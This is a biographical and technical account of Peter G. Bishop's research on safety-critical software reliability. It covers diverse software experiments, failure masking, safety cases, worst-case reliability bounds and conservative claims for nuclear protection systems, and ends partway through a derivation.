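# Peter G. Bishop: a career in software reliability at the CEGB, Adelard and City St George's, University of London

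## Background and early work in the electricity industry, 1973 to the early 1990s

Peter G. Bishop is a British engineer who studies how much reliability people can justifiably claim for safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down a nuclear reactor. He spent the first part of his career in the research laboratories of the UK electricity industry. He is now Chief Scientist at the consultancy Adelard and a professor at City St George's, University of London, where he shares a chair with Robin Bloomfield.

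### Why software reliability is hard to show

Relays wear out, so engineers can run a few hundred until they break and estimate from the record how soon the next one will fail. Software fails because of design faults rather than wear. Someone misunderstood the requirement or wrote a line of code wrongly, and the mistake is in every copy from the first day. A second computer running the same program protects against a broken circuit board but not against a mistake in the program. Testers cannot try every input either. A program that reads twelve sensors, each with a thousand possible values, has 10^36 possible combinations of readings at any one moment, and many programs also carry values over from one cycle to the next. Testers have to try a sample and infer from it how the program will handle the rest.

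A *fault* is a defect in a program, and a *failure* is the wrong behaviour that people see when some input triggers the fault. Lawrence (1993), in *Software Reliability and Safety in Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems*, a report to the US nuclear regulator, places an *error* between the two. An error is a wrong internal state of the computer, caused by the fault. It stays latent until the program uses it, and may or may not then cause a visible failure.

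A *protection system* stays idle until a plant enters a dangerous state, and must then shut the plant down. Each such occasion is a *demand*, and the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that the system fails to act on a randomly chosen demand. The *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and a pfd means little without it. Any given input either triggers a fault or does not, so a change in how often each input occurs will change the failure rate even if the code stays the same, as Bishop (1993) pointed out in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*.

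The basic calculation runs as follows. Testers draw n demands at random from the operational profile, each independent of the last, and the program handles all of them correctly. If its true pfd is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Now choose a small number a, say 0.01, and solve

(1 − p)^n = a

for p. The answer is a *confidence bound*: a value that the true pfd is said not to exceed, with confidence 1 − a. The reasoning is that a program any worse than p would have had less than a 1% chance of getting through the test. Turned round, the formula gives the length of test that a claim requires, n = ln a / ln(1 − p). To claim a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure. At 95% confidence they need about 3,000. Each further factor of ten in the claim multiplies the work by ten, so a pfd of one in a million takes 4.6 million demands. One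 failure spoils the sum, and so does a test profile that differs from real use or a tester who cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### From process automation to reliability research

Bishop has a BSc and an MSc in physics and is a Chartered Engineer. He worked in the laboratories of the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state utility that ran power stations in England and Wales until 1990, and of National Power, one of its successors. City St George's, University of London gives no dates for these posts, but describes the early work as process automation, the use of computers to run plant.

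The publication list on Bishop's older profile at City, University of London (now City St George's) starts in 1973 with a paper on the design of an input/output scheduler in a high-level language. In 1976 he wrote "Computing in miniature", an article for *Physics in Technology* on the microprocessor, which was then a new device. A paper on a simulator for a network of co-operating microprocessors followed in 1977, and a year later he and two co-authors asked in *Electronics and Power* whether microcomputers were "miracle or myth". In 1979 he published on the design of software for distributed control systems, in which several small computers share control. He was still publishing in this area in 1986, when he co-wrote a paper on substation control with F. D. Pullen, who also worked with him on the reliability studies described below.

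By then software reliability was becoming his main subject. The laboratories had good reason to be interested in it, because a utility that uses computers to shut down reactors has to state how far it trusts them, and the arithmetic above shows that high trust is hard to justify.

### The Project on Diverse Software

One way round the arithmetic is to use *diverse software*, which means two or more programs that separate teams write to the same requirement, so that they are less likely to fail together. The practice is also called N-version programming. If two programs fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is the product of their separate chances. Two programs with a pfd of 0.001 each would then make a pair with a pfd of one in a million. Testers could support the figure for each program with thousands of demands, whereas testing the pair as a whole would take millions.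 N versions cost around N times as much as one, though this objection has weakened lately. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that large language models write programs cheaply. The harder problem is that the programs may not fail independently.

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) was an early attempt to find out. *PODS* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986) had co-authors from the CEGB, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in Norway and VTT in Finland. An earlier conference paper, *Project on diverse software* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1985), also had a co-author from the Nippon Atomic Industry Group in Japan. IFE's list of its projects, *Digital Instrumentation & Control*, gives 1983–1988 as the combined dates for PODS and its successor.

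The partners wanted to know whether diverse software was worth having. They also wanted to evaluate the specification language X-SPEX, to compare the productivity and reliability of high-level and low-level programming languages, and to record how faults enter a program and how people find them. The task was a reactor over-power trip, which the UK Atomic Energy Authority specified. The program calculates the reactor's power from plant readings, using linear and non-linear equations, and orders a shutdown if the power is too high. It also raises diagnostic signals, for instance when a reading is out of range.

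Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of the program, using two specifications and two programming languages between them. Each version went through its own careful development and testing, as in an ordinary industrial project. The partners then ran all three against each other in a special test harness, a method called *back-to-back testing*. The programs receive identical inputs, and any disagreement between their outputs means that at least one of them is wrong.

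The comparison exposed seven faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives the fullest account of them. Five each occurred in only one version, and the other two each occurred in two versions. All seven came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements specification, which the programmers had resolved in different ways. With experienced programmers and good quality control, the tests found no design faults.

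Bishop regarded this as an extreme case of a pattern that other experiments had shown more mildly. In a German experiment, also on a reactor trip, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Coding slips tend to be found early, while a misreading of the requirement can survive to the end. His review, which draws on several experiments, gives mixed answers to the project's other questions. Relatively formal notations reduced the faults that come from vague specifications. Low-level assembler produced the most faults and strongly typed languages fewer, but the choice of language made little difference to how many faults the versions had in common. He saw less reason to use two specifications routinely, because they might not be equivalent.

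Three programs for one simple task are a small sample, and back-to-back testing cannot reveal a mistake that every version shares. In a follow-up called STEM (Software Test and Evaluation Methods, 1987), the partners re-ran PODS with back-to-back testing and found a common fault in the final programs, which they had until then treated as perfect. The fault had been missed because an acceptance test was incorrect.

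As a way of finding faults, though, the method did very well in the re-run, catching 31 of 33 distinct faults. Of the two it missed, one was a small computational error within the permitted tolerance, and the other was arguably not a fault. Experiments elsewhere had lower detection rates, 18 of 27 in one and 123 of 270 in another, and Bishop attributed part of the gap to procedure. Those experimenters had counted a fault as found only when a majority of versions outvoted the faulty one. If two versions share a mistake, the vote goes against the correct program. In STEM, the partners examined all three programs after any disagreement and tested again after each repair, which revealed faults that earlier ones had hidden.

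### How separately written programs fail together

While PODS was under way, an American experiment damaged the case for multiplying probabilities. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) tested 27 programs written to one specification for a missile launch interceptor and rejected independence with high confidence. The programmers had tended to make similar mistakes, and Knight and Leveson concluded that any analysis of N-version reliability must allow for dependent errors. Some critics objected that the programmers were students, but Eckhardt and Lee supported the result with a theoretical analysis, which showed that if some inputs are harder to get right than others, separate teams will tend to go wrong on the same ones.

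The PODS programs allowed a closer look, because the faults in their early versions were known one by one. The researchers built modified programs in which they could switch on individual faults, and measured how often each fault caused a failure alone and how often each pair caused failures together. For faults a and b they calculated a dependency factor

D = P_ab / (P_a × P_b)

where P_ab is the observed rate of joint failure and the product below it is the rate that independence would predict. Independent faults give D = 1.

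The two published accounts of the results differ slightly in emphasis. In *PODS revisited*, Bishop and Pullen (1988) reported that non-identical faults caused coincident failures at roughly the rate that independence predicts, and took this as support for diversity. The 1995 review puts more weight on the spread in the values of D, which ran from far above 1 to far below it, well outside the 95% limits for independence. The two accounts are compatible if most pairs of different faults had values near 1, but an assessor vouching for a particular pair of programs has more reason to worry about the extremes.

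Most of the high values came from specification faults that two versions shared. The very low values came from pairs in which one program, when it failed, always gave a 1 and the other always gave a 0. Only one of those answers can be wrong at a time, so the two never failed together. The remaining clusters of fault pairs, which had high and almost equal values of D, were puzzling. Two of them involved failures on the same one-bit output, but the faults, their input variables and their failure rates had little or nothing in common.

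Bishop and Pullen explained the cause in "Failure Masking", a 1989 conference paper. The output was the OR of several conditions, so it was 1 if any of them was 1. If a fault in the first program sometimes turned one condition from 0 into 1, the error was hidden whenever another condition was correctly 1, because the output should have been 1 anyway. The error was visible only when all the other conditions were 0. A different fault in the second program, affecting another condition in the same OR, was also visible only when the correct output was 0. Both programs were reading the same plant, so these moments coincided, and Bishop compared the OR to a shutter that opens on both programs at once.

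In an invented example, two programs each have an internal error on one cycle in 100, independently of each other, and the correct output is 0 on one cycle in ten. The errors are visible only when the correct output is 0, so each program fails visibly on one cycle in 1,000. If these visible failures were independent, both programs would fail together on one cycle in a million. They actually fail together whenever the correct output is 0 and both internal errors are present. The rate is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one cycle in 100,000, which is ten times the rate expected under independence. In general, with internal error rates e_a and e_b and a probability P_0 that the correct output is 0, the visible failure rates are e_a × P_0 and e_b × P_0, the joint rate is e_a × e_b × P_0, and the dependency factor D is 1/P_0. The error rates cancel out, which is why such different faults had produced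 almost the same dependency factor.

Writing the programs in separate offices and different languages does not prevent this correlation, because it comes from the function that the programs have to compute. AND gates can also mask errors, as can maximum and minimum functions, IF statements and the clipping of a reading to a permitted range. Any step that turns many values into fewer can do so, so some masking must occur in every program. The missile launch specification contained many OR gates. Bishop estimated that masking alone could give dependency factors of ten to a hundred there, and suggested that the American experiment might be close to a worst case.

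Masking does not explain everything, however. A later NASA experiment on inertial guidance left very little scope for it, yet the average group of three programs still failed a quarter as often as a single program, mainly because different teams had misunderstood the problem in nearly the same way. Masking is also easier to deal with than such shared misunderstandings, because suitable design can remove it, as Bishop and Pullen noted.

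### Failures that come in bursts

The same known faults led to a second finding, which bears on the formula (1 − p)^n itself. Bishop and Pullen studied the faults in two of the PODS programs, both written in Fortran. When they drew new random inputs for every cycle, the intervals between failures matched a constant probability of failure. They then moved each input by a small random step from its last value, which is closer to a real plant, where readings drift. The average failure rate hardly changed, but the longer a program had run without failing, the less likely it was to fail on the next cycle.

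Bishop explained this by the shape of the faults in the space of possible inputs. He plotted slices through that space around known failure points and found that, for all 30 faults he examined, the inputs that triggered the fault formed one continuous region, or "blob". Inputs that have just left a blob are still near it and may soon return, but after a long run without failures they are probably far away. He admitted that the application was simple and that many of these were large faults that developers had caught early, unlike the ones that remain in working software. He therefore also argued on theoretical grounds that blobs should be typical wherever a program computes smoothly varying quantities.

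Small steps between inputs can greatly lengthen the time between failures. In one simulation, a fault filled a tenth of the input space. With fresh random inputs, a program with that fault would last nine cycles on average between failures. With inputs that moved by at most 3% per cycle, the average run without failure lasted more than 100 cycles, and a program that had already survived for long enough would run for over 5,000 more on average. Thousands of successful cycles in steady conditions are weak evidence of reliability because they are not independent trials. Failures come in bursts, and they become more likely when conditions change fast. Bishop gave the example of an aircraft that flies straight and level without trouble and then has to abort a landing. He suggested that tests with unusually large steps between inputs might serve as accelerated testing, with the results scaled back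 to normal conditions.

### Whether diversity is worth the money

In 1995 Bishop combined these ideas in a probability argument. Suppose that each version has a probability q of being free of faults. A majority vote among three versions is certain to be right if at least two are fault-free, which has a probability of q²(3 − 2q). At q = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so three versions are no safer than one. At q = 0.9 the risk is about a third of that of a single program, and at q = 0.99 about a thirtieth. The calculation is pessimistic, because it assumes that faulty versions always share their faults. Bishop called it "essentially a gambling argument" and doubted that anyone would accept it as a case for safety-related software. But it led him to the conclusion, which he thought almost paradoxical, that diversity gives the greatest confidence when the software is already unlikely to contain design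 faults, so it cannot replace careful quality control.

The PODS result supported the same conclusion. If the surviving faults come from the specification, all three programs may correctly implement the wrong requirement. Bishop therefore preferred diversity at a higher level where a plant allows it, with protective systems that work on different principles. He thought diverse programs made more sense for systems such as railway interlocking, where the requirements are long settled and there is no functional alternative.

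In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a study for the UK nuclear industry, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) argued that an experiment of this kind could measure the benefit of a given practice in one case, at great expense, but would not show that the benefit would hold for another system. They advised keeping the development teams separate and adding other differences where they are cheap and do no evident harm.

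### Sizewell B, the *Techniques Directory* and reviewing

During his laboratory years, Bishop was also "heavily involved" in assessing the software of the Primary Protection System at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, according to his profile at City St George's, University of London. The profile gives no more detail about his role in the assessment. It also lists his research on formal specification, verification and testing, and fault tolerance.

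Bishop edited the *Techniques Directory*, the third volume of *Dependability of Critical Computer Systems*, which Elsevier Applied Science published in 1990. It is his only editorial work on record. His university profile lists no journal editorship, but it does list him as a member of the College of Reviewers for the Canada Research Chairs Program, which funds research posts for leading and emerging academics. By 1993 he had moved to Adelard, and his paper on bursts of failure was published with the firm's east London address.

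## Adelard, safety cases and a worst-case reliability formula, 1990s to 2001

Adelard is a London consultancy that advises industry on the safety and dependability of computer systems. The University of Edinburgh's *Partners* page dates its founding to 1987. Robin Bloomfield, one of the founders, had studied natural sciences at Cambridge and worked as a research officer at the CEGB from 1976 to 1987. His work at the CEGB was on the design and validation of control and safety systems for nuclear power stations, according to his profile at City St George's, University of London. Bishop stayed in the electricity industry longer. He joined Adelard in 1991, four years after it was founded, according to a biographical note in Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011).

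Bloomfield became Bishop's main collaborator. He was already active in policy, and in 1990 wrote SafeIT, a government consultation document on safety-related software. Over the next decade the two worked on how to organise the evidence that a system is safe, and on what an assessor can claim about a program when nobody knows which faults remain in it.

### The safety case method

Tests, diverse programs and careful development each give some reason to trust a protection system, but one alone is seldom enough. A *safety case* combines such evidence in a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment.

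Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, traced their version of the idea to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, in which they and Peter Froome, later a colleague at Adelard, had been involved. They first wrote the concepts down in SHIP, a European research project on major industrial hazards, and developed them further in a research programme for the UK nuclear industry. Their version resembles a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958, in which a "warrant" connects evidence to a claim, though they developed theirs somewhat independently.

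There was also a commercial motive. In *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) cited the computer-based protection system of the Darlington reactor in Canada. Assessing the software took about 50 person-years, probably more than developing it, and the delay to the reactor's start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income. Bishop and Bloomfield thought many problems with safety cases arose because engineers treated the case as a "bolt-on" accessory and wrote it after building the system.

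In their method, a case begins with *claims* about properties of the system or its parts, such as reliability, accuracy, response time or security. The *evidence* for a claim can be an established fact, an assumption, or a smaller claim with its own argument underneath. An *argument* links the evidence to the claim by means of rules of inference. Bishop and Bloomfield allowed three kinds:

- A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false conclusion, for example a formal proof that a program meets its specification.
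- A probabilistic argument uses statistics to reach a number, such as a failure rate.
- A qualitative argument relies on compliance with rules that have only an indirect link to the property, such as quality standards or requirements for staff experience.

One example in the paper is the claim that the overall design can meet its target response time. The argument is that the total time is bounded if each subsystem keeps to its own time budget, and the evidence at this level is an assumption that the subsystems can do so. In an invented example, a shutdown system must respond within two seconds, and its designers allow 0.8 seconds for the hardware interfaces and one second for the software. The total is 1.8 seconds, so the system meets its target if both budgets are met.

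The assumption about the software then becomes a claim in a subsidiary safety case for the software alone. Engineers might support the claim with a deterministic argument, by analysing the longest path through the program, and with a probabilistic one, by timing a large number of test runs. Bishop and Bloomfield recommended using two arguments because if one is flawed, the other can still support the claim. The benefit depends on the arguments having independent evidence, and the experiments on diverse programs had shown how easily people can overestimate independence.

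Work on a safety case starts before the detailed design. Engineers first identify the safety functions and the properties that matter, then sketch an architecture and an outline safety case together. They use the outline to compare design options, including the cost of proving each one safe and of maintaining it for decades, because a design that is cheap to build may be very expensive to justify. Bishop and Bloomfield called this "design for assessment", and their rules of thumb were to keep the design simple, avoid novelty and ensure that supporting evidence is easy to obtain.

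Once they have chosen an option, the engineers develop the design and the safety case in detail, working on both in parallel. If subcontractors build the subsystems, the contract can require a safety case from each. The structure of the argument should stay much the same, but the evidence changes. For example, the test coverage achieved replaces the coverage planned. The engineers then combine the subsidiary cases into a final one and submit it for approval. If some assumptions are plausible but still unverified, such as the failure rate of a new component, the approval may be conditional, and the operators must monitor these "areas of concern" and collect field evidence. They must also update the case whenever the system changes.

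The same year, Adelard published a fuller version of the method as a manual, ASCAD. It included material from the nuclear research programme on subjects such as long-term maintenance and the reliability formula described below. The firm had also drafted the safety case requirements in the UK's defence standards. In 1997 one of those standards, Def Stan 00-55, became the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case.

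The 1998 paper reported no comparison between projects that used the method and projects that did not, so its argument that the method lowers costs and risks is based on reasoning and the firm's own experience. Twelve years later, Bloomfield and Bishop wrote that engineers normally broke claims down very informally, seldom made the argument explicit, and had little guidance on which claims to choose. They added that few safety cases were public, which made it hard for outsiders to learn from them.

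### The 1996 worst-case formula

A claim about reliability usually needs a number, and the standard test calculation gives one only for a program that stays unchanged and has not failed. Real software often fails, is corrected and goes back into use. Statisticians already described this process with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures seen so far. These models work reasonably well over short periods, but not over periods many times longer than the failure record. In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) asked instead how unreliable a program could be on average, given how many faults it had at the start.

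Suppose that a fault causes failures at a rate of r per hour, and that someone removes it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives T hours of use is e^(−rT). A surviving fault adds r to the program's failure rate, and a removed one adds nothing, so the expected contribution is

r e^(−rT)

If r is large, the fault is probably gone. If r is small, the fault is probably still there but does little harm. The worst value lies in between, and differentiating with respect to r finds it:

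(1 − rT) e^(−rT) = 0, so r = 1/T

Putting this value back into the expression gives a contribution of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. Whatever its true rate, no fault can contribute more than this on average. For a program that began with N faults, the expected failure rate after T hours is therefore at most

N/(eT)

With 10 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the bound is about 0.0037 failures an hour, or roughly one failure every 270 hours. A single fault after the same 1,000 hours shows why the middle value of r is the worst. At r = 0.01, its expected contribution is less than one failure in a million hours, because the fault has almost certainly been removed by then. At r = 0.0001, it is about 0.00009 failures an hour, and at the worst value, r = 0.001, it is 0.00037.

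*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) lists four assumptions behind the derivation. Removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others. Each rate stays constant, which requires a stable operational profile. No two faults cause failures on the same inputs, so their rates can be added. Every failure is detected, and the fault is corrected at once. The last assumption is easy to relax. If a fault causes d failures before it is fixed, the bound becomes Nd/(eT).

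A constant rate also fits poorly with Bishop's earlier finding that failures come in bursts when inputs change slowly. He and Bloomfield argued that broken assumptions might have little effect on the predictions over the long term. The bound does need adjustment when the operational profile changes. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) showed how to rescale it according to how much more or less often each segment of the code runs. In some cases, Bishop could derive a maximum bound that holds for any change of profile.

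N/(eT) is a limit on the average failure rate, not a confidence bound. A single fault with the worst rate has a 37% chance of surviving, in which case the program fails at a rate of 1/T, nearly three times the bound. If a program has many faults, all with the worst rate, its true failure rate is about as likely to be above N/(eT) as below it. Real faults have a range of rates, which makes a true failure rate above the bound less likely.

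Bishop and Bloomfield compared the formula with industrial and experimental data, which appeared to agree with it. The bound can be extremely pessimistic, but in many cases it was within a factor of three to ten of the observed value. UK practitioners also took up the idea. SARS's *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter of a defence reliability manual, describes a conservative bound of this kind based on the initial number of faults.

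According to the formula, people would have to run and correct a program with a single fault for up to 370 million hours, or about 42,000 years, to guarantee an expected rate of one failure in a billion hours.

### Estimating the number of faults

The formula requires a value for N, the number of faults in the program, which nobody knows. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledged in 2002 that it is difficult to be sure an estimate is close to the true number. If testers find more faults than estimated, the prediction is invalid, and the theory has no standard way to revise it.

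One reply was to estimate N from the way the program was developed. *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments* (Bloomfield and Guerra, 2002) described a "barrier model", in which each stage of development introduces some number of faults per thousand lines of code, and each review or test is a barrier that catches a fraction of them. In an invented example, programmers introduce 20 faults per thousand lines, a code review catches 60%, and testing catches 80% of the rest. That leaves 20 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.6 faults per thousand lines. If the review catches only 30%, 2.8 are left, and the failure-rate bound rises in proportion.

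Bloomfield and Guerra tried the model on records from a company that makes safety-critical systems, and used data from PODS and other sources to set typical values. They examined one project of about 1,500 lines in detail. Its code and design reviews had caught at most about 30% of the faults present, whereas published industry figures were mostly between 70% and 90%, so an assessor who relied on those figures would have been much too optimistic. The project had no field data yet, so they could not check the final estimate against real use. They warned that a conservative model does not necessarily give conservative results, because its results depend on the numbers put into it.

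N may also be less than one. An assessor may care only about faults that cause dangerous failures, and in some systems these were 3% to 10% of the total. A program with ten expected faults might then have 0.3 to 1 expected dangerous faults. To use such figures, Bishop and Bloomfield extended the theory from a failure rate to the chance of running for a further time t without failure.

For one fault, this chance is

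1 − e^(−rT) + e^(−rT) × e^(−rt)

The first two terms are the chance that the fault is already gone, and the last is the chance that it remains but causes no failure during t. If t equals T, the worst value of r is (ln 2)/T. The fault then has an even chance of remaining and, if it remains, an even chance of causing no failure during t, so the program runs for t without failure with a probability of 1 − 1/2 + 1/4, or 75%. The probability is 56% with two faults and 24% with five. A formula that Littlewood and Strigini published in 1993 gives 50%. It assumes at the outset that all failure rates are equally likely and uses only the time since the last failure.

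The two approaches differ most when N is below one. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the program contains a dangerous fault, the chance of surviving stays at 90% or more however long the program runs. After a hundred times the test period, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of only 1%. Almost all of this difference comes from the initial belief that the program is probably free of dangerous faults. If an assessor puts the probability of no dangerous faults at one half, the theory supports a 50% chance of survival without any testing. Bishop and Bloomfield thought such beliefs were difficult to justify, so they suggested testing as if there were one fault, even when the assessor strongly believes there are none.

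### Allowing for a spread of failure rates

The 1996 bound is pessimistic because it gives every fault the worst possible failure rate. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) argued that real rates are widely spread and follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A faulty line deep inside a program runs only if a series of branches all go the right way. The chance of reaching it is the product of many separate chances, and such products tend towards a log-normal distribution.

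If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, the bell curve is never higher than 1/(√(2π)σ). Replacing the curve with this peak value everywhere can only overstate the program's failure rate, and the sum over all possible rates then gives a new bound:

N/(√(2π) σT)

The new formula replaces the e in the old one with √(2π)σ, which is about 5.0 for σ = 2 and 7.5 for σ = 3. With 10 faults and 1,000 hours, the bound falls from 0.0037 failures an hour to 0.0020 for σ = 2 or 0.0013 for σ = 3. The old formula gives the lower figure when σ is below about 1.08, and an assessor can use whichever is lower.

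Data on operating systems from IBM and Stratus, a computer manufacturer, gave values of σ between 2.6 and 3.5. Bishop and Bloomfield also measured an antenna program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The rates at which its blocks of code ran gave σ values of about 2.4 to 2.5. The program's 28 measured faults seemed to lie in typical blocks, and the distribution of the faults' failure rates was close to the prediction.

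The evidence is encouraging but limited. Their model of branching leaves out loops and subroutines, and they tested it on one fairly small program. The new formula also still requires a value for N, and the error in that value could be much larger than the improvement by a factor of two or three.

### Software of uncertain pedigree and goal-based regulation

Engineers cannot estimate N from the development process if they don't know what the process was, which is often the case with components they buy or reuse. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, published two reports on this problem by Bishop, Bloomfield and other Adelard staff, who called such components "software of uncertain pedigree", or SOUP.

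The first report, *Methods for assessing the safety integrity of safety-related software of uncertain pedigree*, summarises the evidence that an assessor can probably obtain about such a component. The second, *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree in safety-related applications*, covers how to use this evidence to argue that a safety function is good enough under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. According to Adelard's *Reports* page, the HSE offered the pair to illustrate a principled approach to gathering evidence of how the component performs, applying it within the standard, and building a systematic and transparent argument from it. The reports gave their authors' opinions, not necessarily HSE policy, though the HSE proposed to issue guidance on the subject and invited comments.

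The second report applied much the same reasoning under IEC 61508, although that standard does not require a safety case. Bloomfield and Bishop later listed this as a weakness of the standard. The emphasis on performance suits bought-in software and matches a slogan they used for safety cases in general: "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried".

In "The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation", a 2001 conference paper, Bishop and Bloomfield, with J. Penny and A. Eaton of the Civil Aviation Authority, supported rules that set a goal and leave the means open. Adelard's *Research papers* page gives their example. A prescriptive rule requires the owner of a cliff to install a one-metre-high rail at the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling off and lets the owner choose a fence, a wall or something better.

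Bloomfield and Bishop set out the reasons more fully in 2010. If a company follows a prescriptive rule and an accident still happens, the blame falls on the rule and its makers, although the company is legally responsible for safety. Prescriptive rules also record best practice from when they were written, so in a fast-changing field they soon become outdated and may even prevent a company from adopting a better method. They can also be barriers to trade.

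Goal-based rules make the regulator's work harder in one respect, because judging an argument that some other barrier is as safe as a rail takes more expertise than measuring the rail. The 2001 paper therefore recommended dealing with the practical obstacles as well as adopting the principle. Its main example was SW01, the part of the UK's air traffic rules that covers software in ground equipment. The Civil Aviation Authority had drafted its goal-based approach in 1998 and revised it several times. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later proposed rules with similar top-level goals.

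## Research at City University on conservative reliability claims, 2001 to 2020

Bishop joined City University in 2001 and continued to work at Adelard. He and Bloomfield hold a joint chair in Systems and Software Dependability at the Centre for Software Reliability (CSR), according to City St George's, University of London. By 2004 both men listed Adelard and the university as their affiliations, for instance in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, a workshop paper they wrote with Guerra.

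Bev Littlewood, who works on probability models of software failure, founded the CSR in 1983. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), he and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing can demonstrate reliability only up to a limit. Strigini was then at a research institute in Pisa and later moved to the CSR. Bishop worked with Littlewood on the reliability of paired database servers (2007) and on how much weight to give an expert's confidence (2011). With Strigini he studied how strongly diverse programs might tend to fail together (2014). Andrey Povyakalo, also at the CSR, became his regular co-author on what a test record without failures proves. In 2014 the four of them, with Bloomfield and Peter Popov, published a bound for a protection system with one hardware channel and one software channel.

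### Thousands of programs for one problem

The PODS partners had three programs to compare, and Knight and Leveson had 27. Meine van der Meulen, a research fellow at the CSR, found many more at the UVa Online Judge, a website run by Miguel Revilla of the University of Valladolid. The site sets programming problems, and anyone can submit a solution for a computer to mark. Van der Meulen, Bishop and Revilla published a first study of the submitted programs in 2004. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), reprinted and extended the study.

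They chose a problem called "3n+1", in which a sequence starts from a whole number and continues until it reaches 1. Each even number is followed by half its value, and each odd number by three times its value plus one. Given two numbers, the program has to find the longest sequence that starts from any number between them. People had submitted 66,696 programs, of which 29,102 were in C. The researchers discarded programs with unusable output, programs by anyone who had needed more than 30 attempts, and anything an author submitted after a correct solution. That left 11,951 programs. They ran each one on all 2,500 pairs of numbers from 1 to 50 and compared its answers with the correct ones. Such small numbers could not reveal some faults, such as overflow when a sequence climbs very high.

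The programs produced 516 different sets of results, which surprised the researchers because the task was so simple. Many programs failed in exactly the same way, so the researchers grouped them by their results. In the most common groups, 31% of the programs ignored the possibility that i might be larger than j, and another 14% tried to handle that case but got it wrong. Only 0.3% had a fault in the sequence calculation itself. As in PODS, most of the faults came from how programmers had read the specification.

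With so many programs, the researchers could also measure the *difficulty* of each input, the share of programs that fail on it, which Eckhardt and Lee had treated only in theory. The average difficulty is the chance that one randomly chosen program fails, and the average of the squared difficulty is the chance that two fail together. If every input is equally difficult, the two programs fail independently. But suppose that 20% of programs fail on each input in one half of the inputs, and none fail on the other half. A single program then fails on an average of 10% of inputs, and two programs fail together on an average of 2%, twice the 1% that independence predicts.

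In the final submitted versions, the average program failed on 6.2% of inputs. Both programs in an average pair failed on 0.52% of inputs, 1.33 times the rate expected if programs failed independently. For first attempts the ratio was 1.48. Bishop, van der Meulen and Julian Bentley found a ratio of only 1.02 to 1.04 in a study of over 6,000 programs written for another problem on the site.

These results favour diversity much more than Knight and Leveson's, but they come from very unreliable programs. One large mistake dominated the failures, and ordinary testing would probably have removed it. People who submitted programs to the site also learned only that their program had failed, not on which input. The thesis, which drew on a collection of over 2.5 million programs for many problems, found near-independence among unreliable programs. Among reliable ones, pairing reduced the chance of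 an undetected failure about a hundredfold on average. If two programs with a pfd of 0.0001 failed independently, the reduction would be ten-thousandfold, so the gain is well below what independence would give in the reliability range that matters for a reactor or an aircraft.

In a 2015 paper, Bishop modelled how testing affects the proportion of faults that two programs share. He found that this proportion may not change if both programs go through the same tests, but is likely to fall if the tests are different. According to Adelard's summary of the paper, published experiments gave his assumptions some support.

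### What an expert's confidence is worth

The original requirement for Sizewell B's software-based protection system was a pfd no worse than 0.0001, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system also protected the reactor. The regulators accepted that figure, and extensive testing later supported it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recalled that people at the time seemed to be arguing that 0.001 was surely cautious enough to treat as the true value, because they were fairly confident of 0.0001.

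To find out whether such reasoning can be justified, the paper starts from an expert who will say only one thing: that the pfd is at most y, with confidence 1 − x. The expert's chance of a failure on the next demand is the average of all the pfd values that the expert considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is. The worst case puts each share of belief at the highest value it could have. The share 1 − x then sits exactly at y, and the remaining doubt x sits at 1, on a system that always fails. The average is

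(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Suppose the expert wants to claim 0.001 and believes that the pfd is at most 0.0005. The doubt x must then be about 0.0005 as well, since 0.0005 + 0.0005 − 0.00000025 is just under 0.001, so the expert needs 99.95% confidence. Lowering the bound y to 0.0001 hardly helps, because the expert still needs 99.91% confidence. The formula adds the doubt to the bound on the pfd, so nobody can claim a figure smaller than their doubt. Someone who is 99% sure of a pfd below 0.00001 can claim only about 0.01.

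Bishop and colleagues conceded that this is too conservative to be of practical use. It improves quickly once the system has handled some demands without a failure, because a system that always fails could not have passed even one. The doubt x must now sit at some lower value, and the worst one lies between the extremes, for the same reason as in the 1996 bound. For n failure-free demands and small x and y, the bound is roughly

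y + x/(en)

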